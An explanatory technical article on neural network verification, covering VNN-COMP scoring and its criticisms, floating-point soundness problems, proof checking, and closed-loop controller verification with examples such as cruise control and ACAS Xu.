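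Total scores from different years are not comparable because the maximum depends on the number of benchmarks. It was 1,600 in 2025 and 2,400 in 2026. α,β-CROWN scored about 98 per cent of the maximum in both years, so it stayed close to the best tool on each benchmark. These percentages don't measure overall progress, because they would stay the same if every tool solved twice as many queries.

The number of queries solved is a better measure of progress, but the queries also change between editions. The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code, so comparing its results in those two years gives a rough idea of how much the change in queries affects the count.

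| Benchmark | Queries | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 112 | 137 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 153 | 136 |
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 1,070 | 963 |

If the reports are right about the version, changes to the algorithms cannot explain these differences, which must come from the queries, the rules or the tool's setup. Part of α,β-CROWN's improvement on CIFAR-100, from 129 queries to 160, could therefore be due to easier queries.

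Teams also change machines. On NN4Sys, PyRAT solved 40 queries and later 163, but it had also moved from a machine without a graphics processor to one with an A10G. The results don't show how much of the gain came from the new machine.

### Tuning

The strongest criticism is that the competition measures how well a tool performs when its own developers tune it. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, points out that developers see the benchmarks in advance and can adapt both their code and its settings. Other users generally run a tool with its default settings and may not know how to improve them, since most verifiers have dozens of settings.

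Teams differ in how much they tune their tools. NNV's developers used one approach for every benchmark in 2023 but now choose methods for each benchmark separately. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning. On a network that no team has tuned for, NeuralSAT might therefore compare better with its rivals than the ranking suggests, though the competition doesn't test this.

### Participants as proposers and voters

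Teams that entered a tool in 2026 proposed 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks, and the α,β-CROWN team alone proposed or co-proposed seven. This could favour those teams' tools even if everyone acts in good faith, because people tend to propose problems their own methods can handle.

α,β-CROWN's win doesn't depend on the seven benchmarks its team proposed, since it had the best score on all 17 others. On those seven, Vibecheck scored slightly higher, with 646.1 points to α,β-CROWN's 643.9. But the seven account for about half of α,β-CROWN's lead over PyRAT, which averaged 54 on them and 84 on the rest. Some of them contain types of network or calculation that PyRAT handles less well, so the choice of benchmarks affects the size of the lead.

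The vote has a similar weakness, because teams have an incentive to vote for benchmarks their tools support. This probably had little effect on the 2026 ranking, since only six benchmarks were in the extended track and α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck came first and second in both tracks.

The organisers are not independent of the entrants either. Ladner and five of his eight co-authors on the 2026 report belong to teams that entered tools. This is common in a small field. The organisers publish the result files and scoring scripts so that others can check them.

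### Tools that support few types of network

A tool gets 0 for every benchmark it cannot enter, so the total score favors tools that can enter more benchmarks. Bright, which is limited to ReLU networks, entered 11 of the 24. It scored 1000.5 on those 11, compared with 995.4 for PyRAT, but finished seventh overall while PyRAT finished third.

FastBATLLNN has a fast algorithm for one special kind of network, so it could enter only one benchmark in 2023, and it came last of seven overall. An engineer with a ReLU network should look at the results on benchmarks with similar networks rather than at the total score.

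The ranking also leaves out tools that don't enter. Marabou, which came second in 2023, was absent in 2025 and 2026.

### Do the best tools solve the same queries?

Two tools that each solve 80 of 100 queries might solve the same 80, or they might solve all 100 between them. The total score is the same in both cases. König therefore ran his own comparison of eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers, with 100 images per network. He used the default settings and allowed up to an hour per query. The experiments took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

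To measure what a tool adds to the others, König used its *marginal contribution*. If s(V) is the number of queries that at least one tool in the set V solves, the marginal contribution of tool v is

s(V) − s(V without v)

The table shows his results for the three tools that use graphics processors. The queries are all about ReLU networks, with 2,500 for CIFAR-10 photographs and 2,500 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

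| Tool | CIFAR-10: solved | CIFAR-10: marginal contribution | MNIST: solved | MNIST: marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaDNB | 2,332 | 250 | 1,188 | 8 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1,828 | 7 | 2,247 | 0 |
| MN-BaB | 1,639 | 20 | 2,103 | 18 |

Of the three tools, BaDNB performed best on the photographs and worst on the digits. α,β-CROWN solved the most digit queries, but at least one of the other two tools also solved each of them.

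If two tools solve exactly the same queries, both have a marginal contribution of 0, although a user needs one of them. König therefore also calculated the *Shapley value*, which adds the tools one at a time in every possible order and averages how many more queries each one solves when it is added. α,β-CROWN had the highest Shapley value of the three on the digits, at 966 queries, followed by MN-BaB at 903 and BaDNB at 440.

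Combining tools can help even with no extra computing time. Among the tools that run only on CPUs, Neurify solved 915 of the CIFAR-10 queries and VeriNet solved 841. Running both for half an hour each would have solved 963. König also found that in the 2022 competition, nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many queries that the other could not.

This finding probably applies less to the current competition. In 2026, α,β-CROWN left only 209 regular-track queries unsolved, so the other 12 tools together could add at most 6 per cent. ACT's unconfirmed proofs on ViT account for 77 of those 209. But α,β-CROWN's developers had chosen its settings for these benchmarks, and the differences could still be large with default settings on other networks.

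König also questions whether using machines of equal cost makes the comparison fair. A tool that uses a graphics processor normally needs all of it for one query, while a machine with 64 CPU cores could work on 64 queries at once. If the 64-core machine has to take the queries one at a time, its cores may do less useful work.

### The organisers' plans

The organisers acknowledge several of these problems. Ladner and colleagues suggest benchmarks for tracking progress from year to year, less tuning, and a mode in which tools receive many queries together, which could address König's point about ordinary processors. They also want stricter soundness tests and plan to explore using the known answers for benchmarks that have them.

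Kaulen and colleagues had already listed the same ideas in 2025, so progress on them has been slow. Cost is one obstacle, because every additional tool and benchmark requires more rented computing time. The published evaluation software should help, since teams can now do most of their testing on their own machines and the organisers could eventually stop using Amazon's. Outside researchers can also use the software to rerun the competition with default settings.

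## What can make a verdict wrong?

Anyone can replay a counterexample, but the user has to take an unsat verdict on trust unless the tool supplies a proof. The verifier may have a bug, or rounding errors may build up in its calculations. The network may also behave slightly differently on a real machine than in the analysis.

### How the competition settles disagreements

When two VNN-COMP tools disagree, the outcome depends on whether the counterexample is valid. A counterexample file should list an input and the resulting output. Kaulen and colleagues report that some files had no output and others had one that differed from what the organisers calculated. The organisers therefore ignore the listed outputs and run the network themselves with ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running ONNX files.

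A false unsat verdict loses points only if another tool finds a counterexample and the organisers can reproduce it. In 2025 they sometimes couldn't.

### Counterexamples that work on only one machine

While preparing the 2025 results, the organisers found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another. Wu (2025) told the participants about the problem that November in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*. The cause was rounding, which can make the same network return slightly different outputs on different hardware. If an output lies very close to the limit, this difference determines whether it counts as a violation.

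This is why VNN-COMP 2025 had two rankings. The first required a counterexample to violate the property with no tolerance when it was run, while the second let it miss by up to 10⁻⁶. The wrong answers in the table include sat answers without a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Wrong answers, zero tolerance | Wrong answers, 10⁻⁶ | Accepted unsat answers, zero tolerance | Accepted unsat answers, 10⁻⁶ |
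|---|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 1,122 | 740 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 926 | 908 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 747 | 728 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 1,382 | 1,370 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 1,074 | 1,072 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1,493 | 1,493 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 810 | 810 |

Each tool gained exactly as many wrong answers as it lost accepted unsat answers, so the additional errors were unsat answers that a near-miss counterexample contradicted. SobolBox, whose sampling can easily miss a small violation, gave 382 of these 433 answers. The other tools gave 51, so on at least 331 of SobolBox's 382 queries, no other tool had answered unsat.

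Only NNV and nnenum swapped places in the ranking. SobolBox stayed last, and its score fell from 593.3 to 529.0. The drop is small for 382 extra errors, probably because most of them were in one or two benchmarks, and the score for each of those cannot fall below 0.

Neither set of results is clearly right. In the two-neuron network, the claim "y stays below 2.0000005" is true because the maximum is 2. But with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the point (1, 0) counts as a counterexample, so a tool that correctly proved the claim loses points. With zero tolerance, rounding on the organisers' machine can lead them to reject a real counterexample and accept a false proof.

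### What changed in 2026

Ladner and colleagues describe a compromise in which a counterexample's input must now lie exactly inside the input region, because any tolerance there would enlarge the region and change the query. The organisers run the network with fixed versions of ONNX Runtime, ONNX and Python, using the CPU of whichever machine the team chose.

If the output violates the property exactly, the sat answer is correct and every unsat answer to that query is wrong. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool that answered sat still gets full points, but other tools' unsat answers are not marked wrong.

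This protects correct proofs, but two contradictory answers can now both earn full points. For example, the claim "y stays below 2.00005" is true. A tool that proves it gets 10 points, but so does a tool that answers sat and submits (1, 0) as a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the problem remains for outputs extremely close to the limit, because the organisers' own calculation also involves rounding. Keeping the software fixed makes their decision reproducible, but a different setup could still give a different result.

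### Why the order of a sum matters

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary digits of precision. This is enough for every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but just above that only even numbers are available. A computer therefore has to round 16,777,217, and by default it rounds it to 16,777,216. Now consider the sum

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

If the computer works from left to right, the 1 disappears in the first step and the result is 0, but if it subtracts the two large numbers first, the result is 1. With 64-bit numbers, both orders give 1, but the same problem appears when the large numbers reach 2⁵³. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses sums like these to explain why a network can behave differently on different machines.

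Each node in a network adds up many weighted values. The order of the additions depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs the machine processes together. Graphics processors split a sum into parts and calculate them at the same time, so the order can also vary between runs.

Careful verifiers allow for their own rounding by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. The exact result then always lies within the limits, but the result computed on a particular machine may not. For example, if a verifier does the subtraction in the sum above first, no rounding occurs and both limits are 1. This is correct for exact arithmetic, but a 32-bit machine that adds from left to right returns 0.

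### Verified networks that misbehave when they run

Szász and colleagues call a verifier *theoretically sound* if its bounds always contain the exact output, and *practically sound* if they contain every output the deployed network can produce. They proved that interval bound propagation can be theoretically sound without being practically sound when the machine may add numbers in any order. The same is true of CROWN and zonotopes.

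To test existing verification tools, researchers built handwritten-digit classifiers designed to behave normally in some computing environments and fail in others. One classified 98.11 per cent of the test images correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11 per cent with 32-bit numbers. Another, running on a graphics processor with the PyTorch library, classified 0.11 per cent correctly when given one image at a time and 98.11 per cent when given ten at a time.

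They ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on these networks using 100 images. Because each network can misclassify nearly everything in some environment, a practically sound tool should not have proved any image robust.

| What the network's behaviour depends on | Configurations that detected the problem |
|---|---|
| Precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easiest test | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder test | 4 of 10 |
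| Order of additions, hardest test | 0 of 10 |

Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on the harder test to luck, since nothing in those tools' methods guarantees success. The tools included β-CROWN and its cutting-plane extension, both part of α,β-CROWN.

These networks are artificial, and in the hardest test the misbehaviour did not appear in any of the eight environments tested. The researchers argue that a verifier should still cover every order, because it is very difficult to work out which ones a complex environment permits. The results matter most when someone untrustworthy supplies the network and knows where it will run, because that person could hide harmful behaviour from the verifier.

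For a network trained in good faith, the risk is probably much smaller, but it isn't zero. Szász and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shanmugavelu and others, who produced adversarial inputs just by changing the order of operations. The competition's machine-dependent counterexamples also suggest that some risk remains.

Rounding can also make a verifier's verdict wrong for the exact network. According to Szász and colleagues, Zombori and others built a network in 2021 that triggers numerical errors in the optimisation program some verifiers rely on. In tests by Szász and colleagues, three verifiers gave wrong verdicts on this network, but those that relied on bound propagation alone did not. Also in 2021, Jia and Rinard exploited differences in precision between the verifier and the deployed network.

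Practical soundness is easier if the machine always performs the same operations in the same order. Bound propagation is then practically sound, provided it follows that order and the machine's precision and rounding rules. If the order can vary, the verifier needs to find the orders that give the smallest and largest results. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always work, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding these orders is NP-hard in general.

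Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point and can have a known limit on its rounding error. They have not built a practically sound verifier, and they expect any such tool to need strong assumptions about where the network runs.

PyRAT was not among the tools they tested. Its developers say in the 2026 competition report that it maintains floating-point soundness on CPUs, but do not claim this for GPUs.

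### Is exact arithmetic still useful?

Roy and colleagues defend the `real` type in VNN-LIB 2.0 as a transitional measure. It lets existing tools keep taking part while their developers work towards full floating-point support.

This seems reasonable, because a proof about exact numbers can support a conclusion about a real machine if it leaves enough margin for rounding error. Suppose rounding never changes y in the running example by more than 0.01. A proof that the exact y stays below 2.49 then guarantees that the computed y stays below 2.5 on every machine where that limit holds.

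The 0.01 is hard to establish. In Szász and colleagues' networks, the difference between the exact and the computed output can be large enough to change almost every classification, so a small margin isn't safe just because rounding errors are usually tiny. Someone has to calculate a limit on the error for the particular network, and `real` doesn't require this.

Choosing `float32` instead specifies the precision, but the order of the additions still depends on how the machine runs the ONNX file. VNN-LIB 2.0 also assumes that a network is a function, with one output for each input. A machine that adds in a different order on each run may not fit this assumption.

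### Benchmarks with known answers

Ordinary bugs also cause wrong verdicts. SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench are designed to reveal them with queries whose answers the designers know in advance.

For SAT ReLU, the benchmark of 3-SAT formulas mentioned earlier, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas and turned each into a network with one hidden layer and two outputs. The first output reaches 1 if every clause is true. The second is positive if any input is not exactly 0 or 1. A counterexample must make the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0, which rules out inputs such as 0.5.

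In 2026, SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers on SAT ReLU and CORA gave one. CORA answered all 50 unsatisfiable formulas and 49 of the satisfiable ones correctly, so its error was on a satisfiable formula. Agate had 42 errors, at least some of which probably came from the bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

In 2025, every query in the SoundnessBench benchmark was sat, so any unsat answer pointed to a bug in the verifier. The 2026 version appears to include unsat queries too, since five tools each proved 14 properties. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers, and α,β-CROWN, whose team created the benchmark, gave one.

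Excluding Agate, the 2026 tools gave 180 wrong answers in the regular track. SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench, whose answers are known in advance, account for 24 of them despite containing less than 5 per cent of the queries. Another 140 were on safeNLP, where the answers are not known in advance but tools find hundreds of counterexamples. Disagreements between tools can therefore reveal many errors when counterexamples are easy to find, so known answers are more valuable for queries whose counterexamples are hard to find.

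The competition does not yet use known answers to judge results, so a false unsat verdict on SoundnessBench can still go unpenalized if no other tool finds the planted counterexample. The published totals also don't separate false proofs from errors caused by missing or invalid counterexamples.

Developers can also look for bugs without knowing the correct verdict. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks whether the values inside it stay within the calculated limits. For example, if a tool concluded that x1 + x2 in the running example is at most 1, the input (1, 1) would reveal the mistake. This check takes little computation, but it misses any error that the samples don't expose.

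### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also record its reasoning so that a separate program, called a proof checker, can confirm it. For the claim "y stays below 2.5", a proof could use the three cases from the branch-and-bound example. It assumes that y is at least 2.5 and shows that this is impossible in every case. When both nodes are active, for instance,

y = 2·x1 and x1 ≤ 1

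Multiplying the second condition by 2 gives y ≤ 2, which contradicts y ≥ 2.5. The proof lists each case, the conditions it uses and the numbers to multiply them by. The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole input region, that the conditions come from the query and the network, and that the arithmetic leads to a contradiction. It doesn't search for good splits or slopes, so it can be much simpler than the verifier and easier to trust.

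The main drawback of recording every case is size, because a hard query can have millions. At 100 bytes per case, a record of the 142.3 million cases that α,β-CROWN went through on LSNC without clipping would take up about 14 gigabytes.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2026) describes how to shrink proofs by removing facts that the verifier derived but the proof doesn't need. In the case above, for example, the proof doesn't need the limits on x2. The program traces which facts led to the contradiction, discards the others, and then looks for further dependencies it can remove. The best algorithm made proofs 37 to 82 per cent smaller and cut checking time by 30 to 88 per cent. Verification itself took 7 to 20 per cent longer, which is a modest slowdown if anyone intends to store or check the proof. NeuralSAT's developers have also published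 work on generating and checking proofs (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025).

A proof protects against bugs in the verifier, but not against false assumptions it shares with the proof checker. If both treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, the verdict may still be wrong on a machine that rounds. Szász and colleagues note that verifying with exact arithmetic solves this problem only if the deployed network also uses exact arithmetic.

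If the competition required proofs, the organisers could check ACT's unconfirmed answers on the ViT benchmark directly.

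## What changes when the network controls a system that moves continuously in time?

A VNN-COMP query is about one pass through a network. When a network steers a car or an aircraft, its output changes the vehicle's motion, which changes the network's next input, and the cycle repeats many times. Engineers call this a *closed loop* and the physical system in it the *plant*. A question about the network alone is *open-loop*.

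### Plant, controller, starting set and horizon

A differential equation describes the plant:

dx/dt = F(x, u)

Here x is the plant's state and u is the control signal, such as the acceleration that the controller asks for. The controller N is a network that reads the state every h seconds and keeps its output constant until the next reading. This is known as *sample-and-hold*. If k counts the readings, starting from 0, then

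u(t) = N(x(k·h)) for k·h ≤ t < (k + 1)·h

The problem also needs a starting set, which contains every state the plant may start in, and a time horizon, which is how long the requirement applies.

A cart on a straight track makes a simple example. It has position x and velocity v, and the controller sets its acceleration u:

dx/dt = v
dv/dt = u

Control engineers call this plant a double integrator, because integrating the acceleration twice gives the position. Suppose the controller reads the state once per second and uses u = −2·v, intended to slow the cart. A network with two ReLU nodes can compute this as 2·ReLU(−v) − 2·ReLU(v).

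If the cart starts at x = 0 with v = 1, the controller's first output is −2. It holds this for one second, during which

v(t) = 1 − 2·t
x(t) = t − t²

After one second the cart is back at x = 0 with v = −1. The controller outputs 2, the cart makes the same trip on the other side of 0, and at two seconds it is back at 0 with its original velocity. It repeats this cycle forever, with x = 0 at every reading.

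### What happens between two readings

Suppose that positions of 0.2 or more are unsafe. The cart is at 0 at every reading, but halfway through the first second it is at 0.25, and it spends about 0.45 seconds in the unsafe region. A program that checks only the moments when the controller reads the state would wrongly classify the system as safe.

Calculating the motion in steps can introduce another error. ARCH-COMP, the competition for networks that control moving systems, defines its benchmarks in continuous time but also provides discrete versions. As Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, explain, these use the forward Euler method, which assumes that the rate of change stays constant during each step:

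x(k + 1) = x(k) + F(x(k))·Δt

For the cart, a single one-second step holds the velocity at 1, so it gives a final position of x = 1 instead of the true 0. Shorter steps reduce the error. Ten steps of 0.1 seconds give a final position of 0.1 and a peak of 0.30, while the true peak is 0.25.

These errors are on the cautious side because the predicted peak is too high, but errors can also go the other way. A cart that starts at rest and accelerates at 2 reaches x = 1 after one second, while a single Euler step over the same second leaves it where it started. A proof about the discrete version therefore doesn't automatically apply to the real plant.

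Leaving out the hold also changes the problem. If the controller reacted continuously, the cart's velocity would fall as e⁻²ᵗ and the cart would approach x = 0.5. That would violate the claim "x stays below 0.3", which is true with sample-and-hold because x peaks at 0.25.

This difference has affected results at ARCH-COMP. One of its four tools in 2026, immrax, supports only continuous feedback, so it analyzes every benchmark without the sample-and-hold. Manzanas Lopez (2025) reports that this led to different results on two benchmarks in the previous edition, a pendulum and the attitude control of a rigid body. Two tools can give different results without either having a bug, because they are solving different problems.

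### The cruise control problem

One of the 12 ARCH-COMP benchmarks is about a car that follows another car, which suddenly brakes. Three equations describe each car:

dx/dt = v
dv/dt = a
da/dt = −2·a + 2·c − 0.0001·v²

Here x is the car's position, v its speed, a its acceleration and c the acceleration that its driver or controller commands. The third equation makes the car respond to a command with a short delay, and its last term represents air drag. The lead car's command is −2 throughout. A network with five layers of 20 nodes computes the following car's command from the set speed (30), the desired time gap (1.4 seconds), the car's own speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed.

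The starting set is a box:

| | Lead car | Following car |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 90 to 110 | 10 to 11 |
| Speed | 32 to 32.2 | 30 to 30.2 |
| Acceleration | 0 | 0 |

The units are presumably metres and seconds. The controller reads the state every 0.1 seconds, and the time horizon is 5 seconds. At every moment until then, the cars must satisfy

x_lead − x_follow ≥ 10 + 1.4·v_follow

At a speed of 30, this check requires a gap of at least 52. That is stricter than requiring no collision, although Sasaki and colleagues describe it as a collision check.

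The table compares this problem with the ordinary query in Demarchi and colleagues' cruise control example, which checks whether the network can return an acceleration outside a permitted range.

| | Ordinary query | Closed-loop problem |
|---|---|---|
| Given | A network | A network, six differential equations and a reading interval |
| Free to vary | The network's inputs | The cars' positions and speeds at the start |
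| Runs of the network | 1 | 50, each depending on the ones before |
| Unsafe set | Accelerations outside the permitted range | States in which the gap is too small |
| When the requirement applies | Once per input | At every moment for 5 seconds |
| Counterexample | An input | A starting state from which the gap becomes too small |

The 5-second horizon is driving time, not the verifier's time limit.

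Checking a counterexample is also harder, because it requires solving the differential equations as well as running the network. A simulation solves them only approximately, so CORA, which takes part in both competitions, simulates first and then calculates guaranteed bounds on any path that appears to break the requirement.

The cruise control requirement is fairly mild. In the worst starting state, the gap is 79, the lead car travels at 32 and the following car at 30.2. The lead car slows to about 23 within 5 seconds. If the following car just kept its speed, the gap would shrink to about 67, still well above the required 52, so a car that doesn't react at all would pass. If the lead car kept braking, the following car would break the requirement between the sixth and seventh second, after the horizon has ended. A proof for this benchmark is a useful test of the tools, but it gives little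 evidence of whether the controller brakes well.

### Some start and some moment

We can state a closed-loop requirement as a formula using the *solution map* φ(x₀, t), which gives the state at time t when the plant starts at x₀. The map includes the effect of the controller's actions up to time t.

With a starting set X₀, an unsafe set U and a time horizon T, the plant is unsafe if

∃ x₀ in X₀, ∃ t in [0, T]: φ(x₀, t) lies in U

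In words, some starting state leads to an unsafe state at some time. This has the same form as an ordinary query, with time as an extra input ranging from 0 to T. If the solution map φ were available as a network, a VNN-COMP tool could check safety over continuous time in a single query. For most plants, no such network exists. Someone could train a network to approximate φ, but the verdict would then apply only to that network.

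Other requirements have a different form. Suppose the plant has to reach a goal G at some moment before T. A violation is now a start from which it never gets there:

∃ x₀ in X₀, ∀ t in [0, T]: φ(x₀, t) lies outside G

VNN-LIB cannot express ∀ ("for every") over continuous time, even if φ is available as a network. The ARCH-COMP benchmarks include both forms.

| Requirement | Example | A violation is |
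|---|---|---|
| Avoid the unsafe set | Cruise control, for 5 seconds | some start, at some moment |
| Stay near the target after settling | A pole balanced on a cart, from 8 to 10 seconds | some start, at some moment in that interval |
| Be at the goal at a fixed time | A navigating robot, at 6 seconds | some start |
| Reach the goal in time | A unicycle, within 10 seconds | some start, at every moment |

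A query can check a finite list of moments, such as the controller's reading times, instead of every moment. For a safety requirement, a violation at a listed moment is real, but a proof doesn't cover the moments in between, as the cart showed. A requirement to reach a goal holds if, from every starting state, the system is in the goal at one of the listed moments. A counterexample to this kind of requirement may be false, because the system may have passed through the goal between listed moments.

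### Why good decisions can add up to a collision

The ACAS Xu properties check one piece of advice at a time. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined whether following the advice of the same 45 prototype networks prevents collisions.

The assumptions favour the system. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the controlled aircraft follows each piece of advice exactly and immediately. The controlled aircraft also flies at a constant speed, turning at 1.5 degrees per second for a weak turn and 3 for a strong one. The networks give new advice every second. A near miss counts as a collision, and means that the two aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. Each encounter starts with the two aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, just outside the system's range.

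The equations of motion contain sines and cosines of the aircraft's heading. But the turn rate is constant between two pieces of advice, so the two components of the velocity follow linear equations. Bak and Tran could therefore calculate exactly where the aircraft had been one second earlier. This let them work backwards from collisions:

1. They divided all possible collisions into 1,267,200 cells, using steps of 500 feet for position, 100 feet per second for speed and 1.5 degrees for heading.
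2. For each cell, they calculated which states lead into it after one second of the advice in question.
3. They kept only the states in which a network gives that advice. To make this a finite task, they rounded each state to a grid before running the network.
4. They repeated the second and third steps until no states were left or the path reached a possible starting state.
5. They replayed any such start with the original networks and no rounding. If this didn't end in a collision, they made the grid finer and tried again.

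The paper proves that, with enough refinement, this process ends with either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a real collision in the original system. The process found a collision in less than a minute, and the paper describes four collisions in detail.

| Aircraft's speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | Duration (s) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | 58 | The aircraft turns as soon as the intruder is in range, but is too slow to escape |
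| 114 | 1,100 | 61 | The aircraft is already clear of the intruder's path, then turns back into it |
| 964 | 1,198 | 75 | The aircraft keeps turning right during the last few seconds |
| 111 | 390 | 159 | The advice switches from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision |

The second case is the most worrying, because there would have been no collision without the system. The networks advise 54 right turns in a row, which gradually bring the aircraft back in front of the intruder. No single piece of advice causes the collision, so a query about one moment can easily miss the problem. Property 3, for example, doesn't apply here, since it covers only aircraft flying at 980 feet per second or more.

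The fourth case shows a different weakness. One of the network's inputs is the direction of the intruder, given as an angle between −π and π. Both ends of this range mean "directly behind", so when the intruder crosses that line, the input jumps from one end to the other even though the intruder has barely moved. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the sudden switch. An ordinary query would normally put the two ends in separate input regions, without requiring the network's advice to agree between them.

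A network can also violate an open-loop property without making the system unsafe, because the plant may never produce the inputs in question or later advice may correct the mistake. Proofs about single decisions are therefore neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for a safe system, although they can still reveal faults.

Random simulation also found collisions, but only at lower speeds. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million random encounters with the aircraft at the same altitude, and about 11 in a million ended in a collision. The aircraft never exceeded 452 feet per second in these collisions, while the backward search found one at 882. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, only about one encounter in 20 million ended in a collision.

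The collisions are strong evidence against these networks, since realistic sensors and pilots would only make the task harder. Bak and Tran also proved that the rounded system is safe, but only for aircraft speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof doesn't cover the original networks, and it relies on the same favourable conditions.

The analysis also checks for collisions only once per second. An aircraft flying at 1,000 feet per second towards an oncoming intruder crosses the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than a second, so in principle the two could come too close between checks. Bak and Tran note that existing methods could extend it to continuous time by enlarging the sets of states.

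### Linking copies of a network in VNN-LIB 2.0

For a plant that moves in steps, VNN-LIB 2.0 can express a closed-loop problem by declaring the controller once for each reading. The query below follows the grammar that Roy and colleagues define, but no benchmark uses it. It covers two seconds of the cart's motion, with starting positions from 0 to 0.1 and starting velocities from 0.5 to 1. Like the earlier examples, it omits the version line.

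```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input S0 real [1,2])
  (declare-output U0 real [1,1]))

(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input S1 real [1,2])
  (declare-output U1 real [1,1]))

; starting set: position, then velocity
(assert (and (>= S0[0,0] 0.0) (<= S0[0,0] 0.1)))
(assert (and (>= S0[0,1] 0.5) (<= S0[0,1] 1.0)))

; S1 is the state after one second
(assert (== S1[0,0]
  (+ S0[0,0] S0[0,1] (* 0.5 U0[0,0]))))
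(assert (== S1[0,1] (+ S0[0,1] U0[0,0])))

; violation: position at least 0.2
; after one second or after two
(assert (or
  (>= S1[0,0] 0.2)
  (>= (+ S1[0,0] S1[0,1] (* 0.5 U1[0,0])) 0.2)))
```

`S0` and `S1` hold the cart's position and velocity at the two readings, and `U0` and `U1` are the controller's outputs. The two equalities describe the plant using the exact formula for one second of constant acceleration, in which the position changes by v + u/2 and the velocity by u. They allow only one value of `S1` for each value of `S0`, even though `S1` is a network input, which the verifier may formally set to any value.

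A query for more steps would need more copies. Each copy would have to name `f` in its `equal-to` statement, because the standard doesn't allow one copy to refer to another.

With u = −2·v, the cart is back at its starting position at each reading, so no reading is above 0.1 and the verdict is unsat. Yet a cart that starts at 0 with velocity 1 enters the unsafe region during the first second, as before. The verdict is correct for the two readings but doesn't cover the time between them. With an Euler step instead of the exact formula, the predicted position after one second could be as high as 1.1 and the verdict would be sat, although the cart never reaches that position.

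For this plant, we can repair the query by making time an input. Only network inputs are free to vary, so time needs a network of its own. Any ONNX file that takes one number and returns it will do, because the query ignores its output. This declaration goes after the other two:

```
(declare-network clock
  (declare-input T real [1,1])
  (declare-output C real [1,1]))
```

The following assertions then replace the final one in the query:

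```
(assert (and (>= T[0,0] 0.0) (<= T[0,0] 1.0)))
(assert (>=
  (+ S0[0,0]
     (* S0[0,1] T[0,0])
     (* 0.5 U0[0,0] T[0,0] T[0,0]))
  0.2))
```

The sum is x + v·t + u·t²/2, the cart's exact position at time t. The verdict is now sat, for example with starting position 0, starting velocity 1 and t = 0.5. This version covers every moment of the first second, and adding an "or" with the same formula for `S1` and `U1` would cover the next second too. But the verifier now has to handle products of three variables, which is harder than handling linear conditions.

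### Where this approach stops

The cart is unusually simple, and larger problems soon become impractical or impossible to write in this form. The cruise control problem needs 50 copies of a network with about 100 nodes, or about 5,000 nodes. Many verifiers would also lose precision from one copy to the next, because any extra values in their bounds for one state carry over into later bounds.

ACAS Xu is harder still, because the previous advice determines which network runs, and VNN-LIB has no way to select a network during a run. When the aircraft stay at the same altitude, any of five networks could run at each second, so a query would have to include all five each time and consider every possible sequence of advice. For the 159-second collision, that means about 800 network copies and up to 5¹⁵⁹ sequences. Bak and Tran avoided most of these sequences by working backwards and discarding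 advice that the networks would not give.

Disturbances add variables. In the unicycle benchmark, an error w between −0.0001 and 0.0001 changes the acceleration. A query can include one value of w for each step, but w may also vary within a step, and a finite number of variables cannot describe every possible variation.

Uncertainty can also come from people. In VerticalCAS, an ARCH-COMP benchmark related to ACAS Xu, the pilot can choose among up to three accelerations each second, which allows up to 59,049 sequences over ten seconds. Tools that cannot check them all may assume that the pilot always takes the middle option or always moves closer to the intruder. For one group of starting states, CORA proved safety under the first assumption but found a violation under the second.

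Trigonometric functions cause a different problem. The unicycle's horizontal position changes at a rate of v·cos(θ), where θ is its heading, and VNN-LIB has no cosine. The plant's equations can go into the ONNX file instead, as in the power-grid benchmark, or something simpler can replace them. Ladner and colleagues describe how the proposers of LSNC-ReLU trained a small ReLU network to approximate a drone's motion, so that verifiers would not have to handle trigonometric functions. A proof that uses this network applies to the real drone only if someone can also bound the approximation error.

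The most basic limit is that few differential equations have a solution we can write as a formula. The cruise control equations contain only additions and multiplications, which VNN-LIB allows. But the drag term depends on the square of the speed, and the resulting motion has no simple formula. A query can therefore state how the car's speed changes at a given moment, but not exactly where the car will be 0.1 seconds later.

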